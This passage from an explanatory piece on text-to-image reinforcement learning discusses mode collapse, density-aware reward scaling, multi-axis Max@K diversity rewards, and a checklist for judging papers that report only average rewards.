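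Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Aware Reward Scaling*, divide each image's reward by the number of similar images in its group, counted with a Gaussian kernel. The balance then comes where each kind's share is proportional to its reward, which for the lighthouse is 0.6/1.1, or 55% photographs. They tested this on a toy task with four equally good targets:

| Training | Average reward | Precision | Recall | Share of each target |
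|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 6.96 | 0.997 | 0.032 | 0%, 0%, 0%, 100% |
| GRPO with density scaling | 4.59 | 0.998 | 0.985 | 24% to 26% |

The collapsed version would score as high as the other or higher on average reward and precision. Only recall and the shares show that it dropped three of the four targets.

Dividing by density has a weakness with preference models because their scores have no fixed zero. Adding 5 to both lighthouse rewards would move the balance from 55% photographs to 50.5%. Shekhawat and colleagues also applied the method to a language model that rewrites prompts for an image generator, leaving the generator unchanged. They report more varied images that still match the prompts well.

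If the evaluator can name the kinds of image that should appear, the reward can include a target for each one. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) scores every image in a batch on each target, takes the best score for each target and adds these up. Once a batch contains an excellent red image, another adds nothing, so the total rises only if the batch includes other colours. After training with seven colours as targets, the generator produced a batch with a strong example of each.

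### Reading a paper that reports only rewards

Kim and Lee's experiments show how much careful work can still leave open. They share noises between methods, use held-out rewards, measure time and give confidence intervals. But all seven scores in their main table are averages over single images, so the table does not show whether eight runs for one prompt would return eight similar pictures. For any such paper, check the following:

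- **Images per prompt.** With one image per prompt, nobody can measure repetition, even from the saved images.
- **Independence of the held-out rewards.** A held-out reward built on the same network or trained on similar votes is a weak check.
- **Budgets.** A result at one setting does not show whether a larger search would undo the gain.
- **Compute.** Function evaluations leave out the verifier, so look for time as well.
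- **Claims about collapse.** Good pictures for different prompts are not evidence of variety within a prompt.
- **What a diversity score covers.** It should describe the images the method returns, not the candidates it considered.
- **Error bars.** If they come from repeated images for the same prompt, the team already has the images it needs to measure variety.
- **Code.** If it is public, eight images for each of a few dozen prompts, with and without the method, are enough to detect a severe loss.
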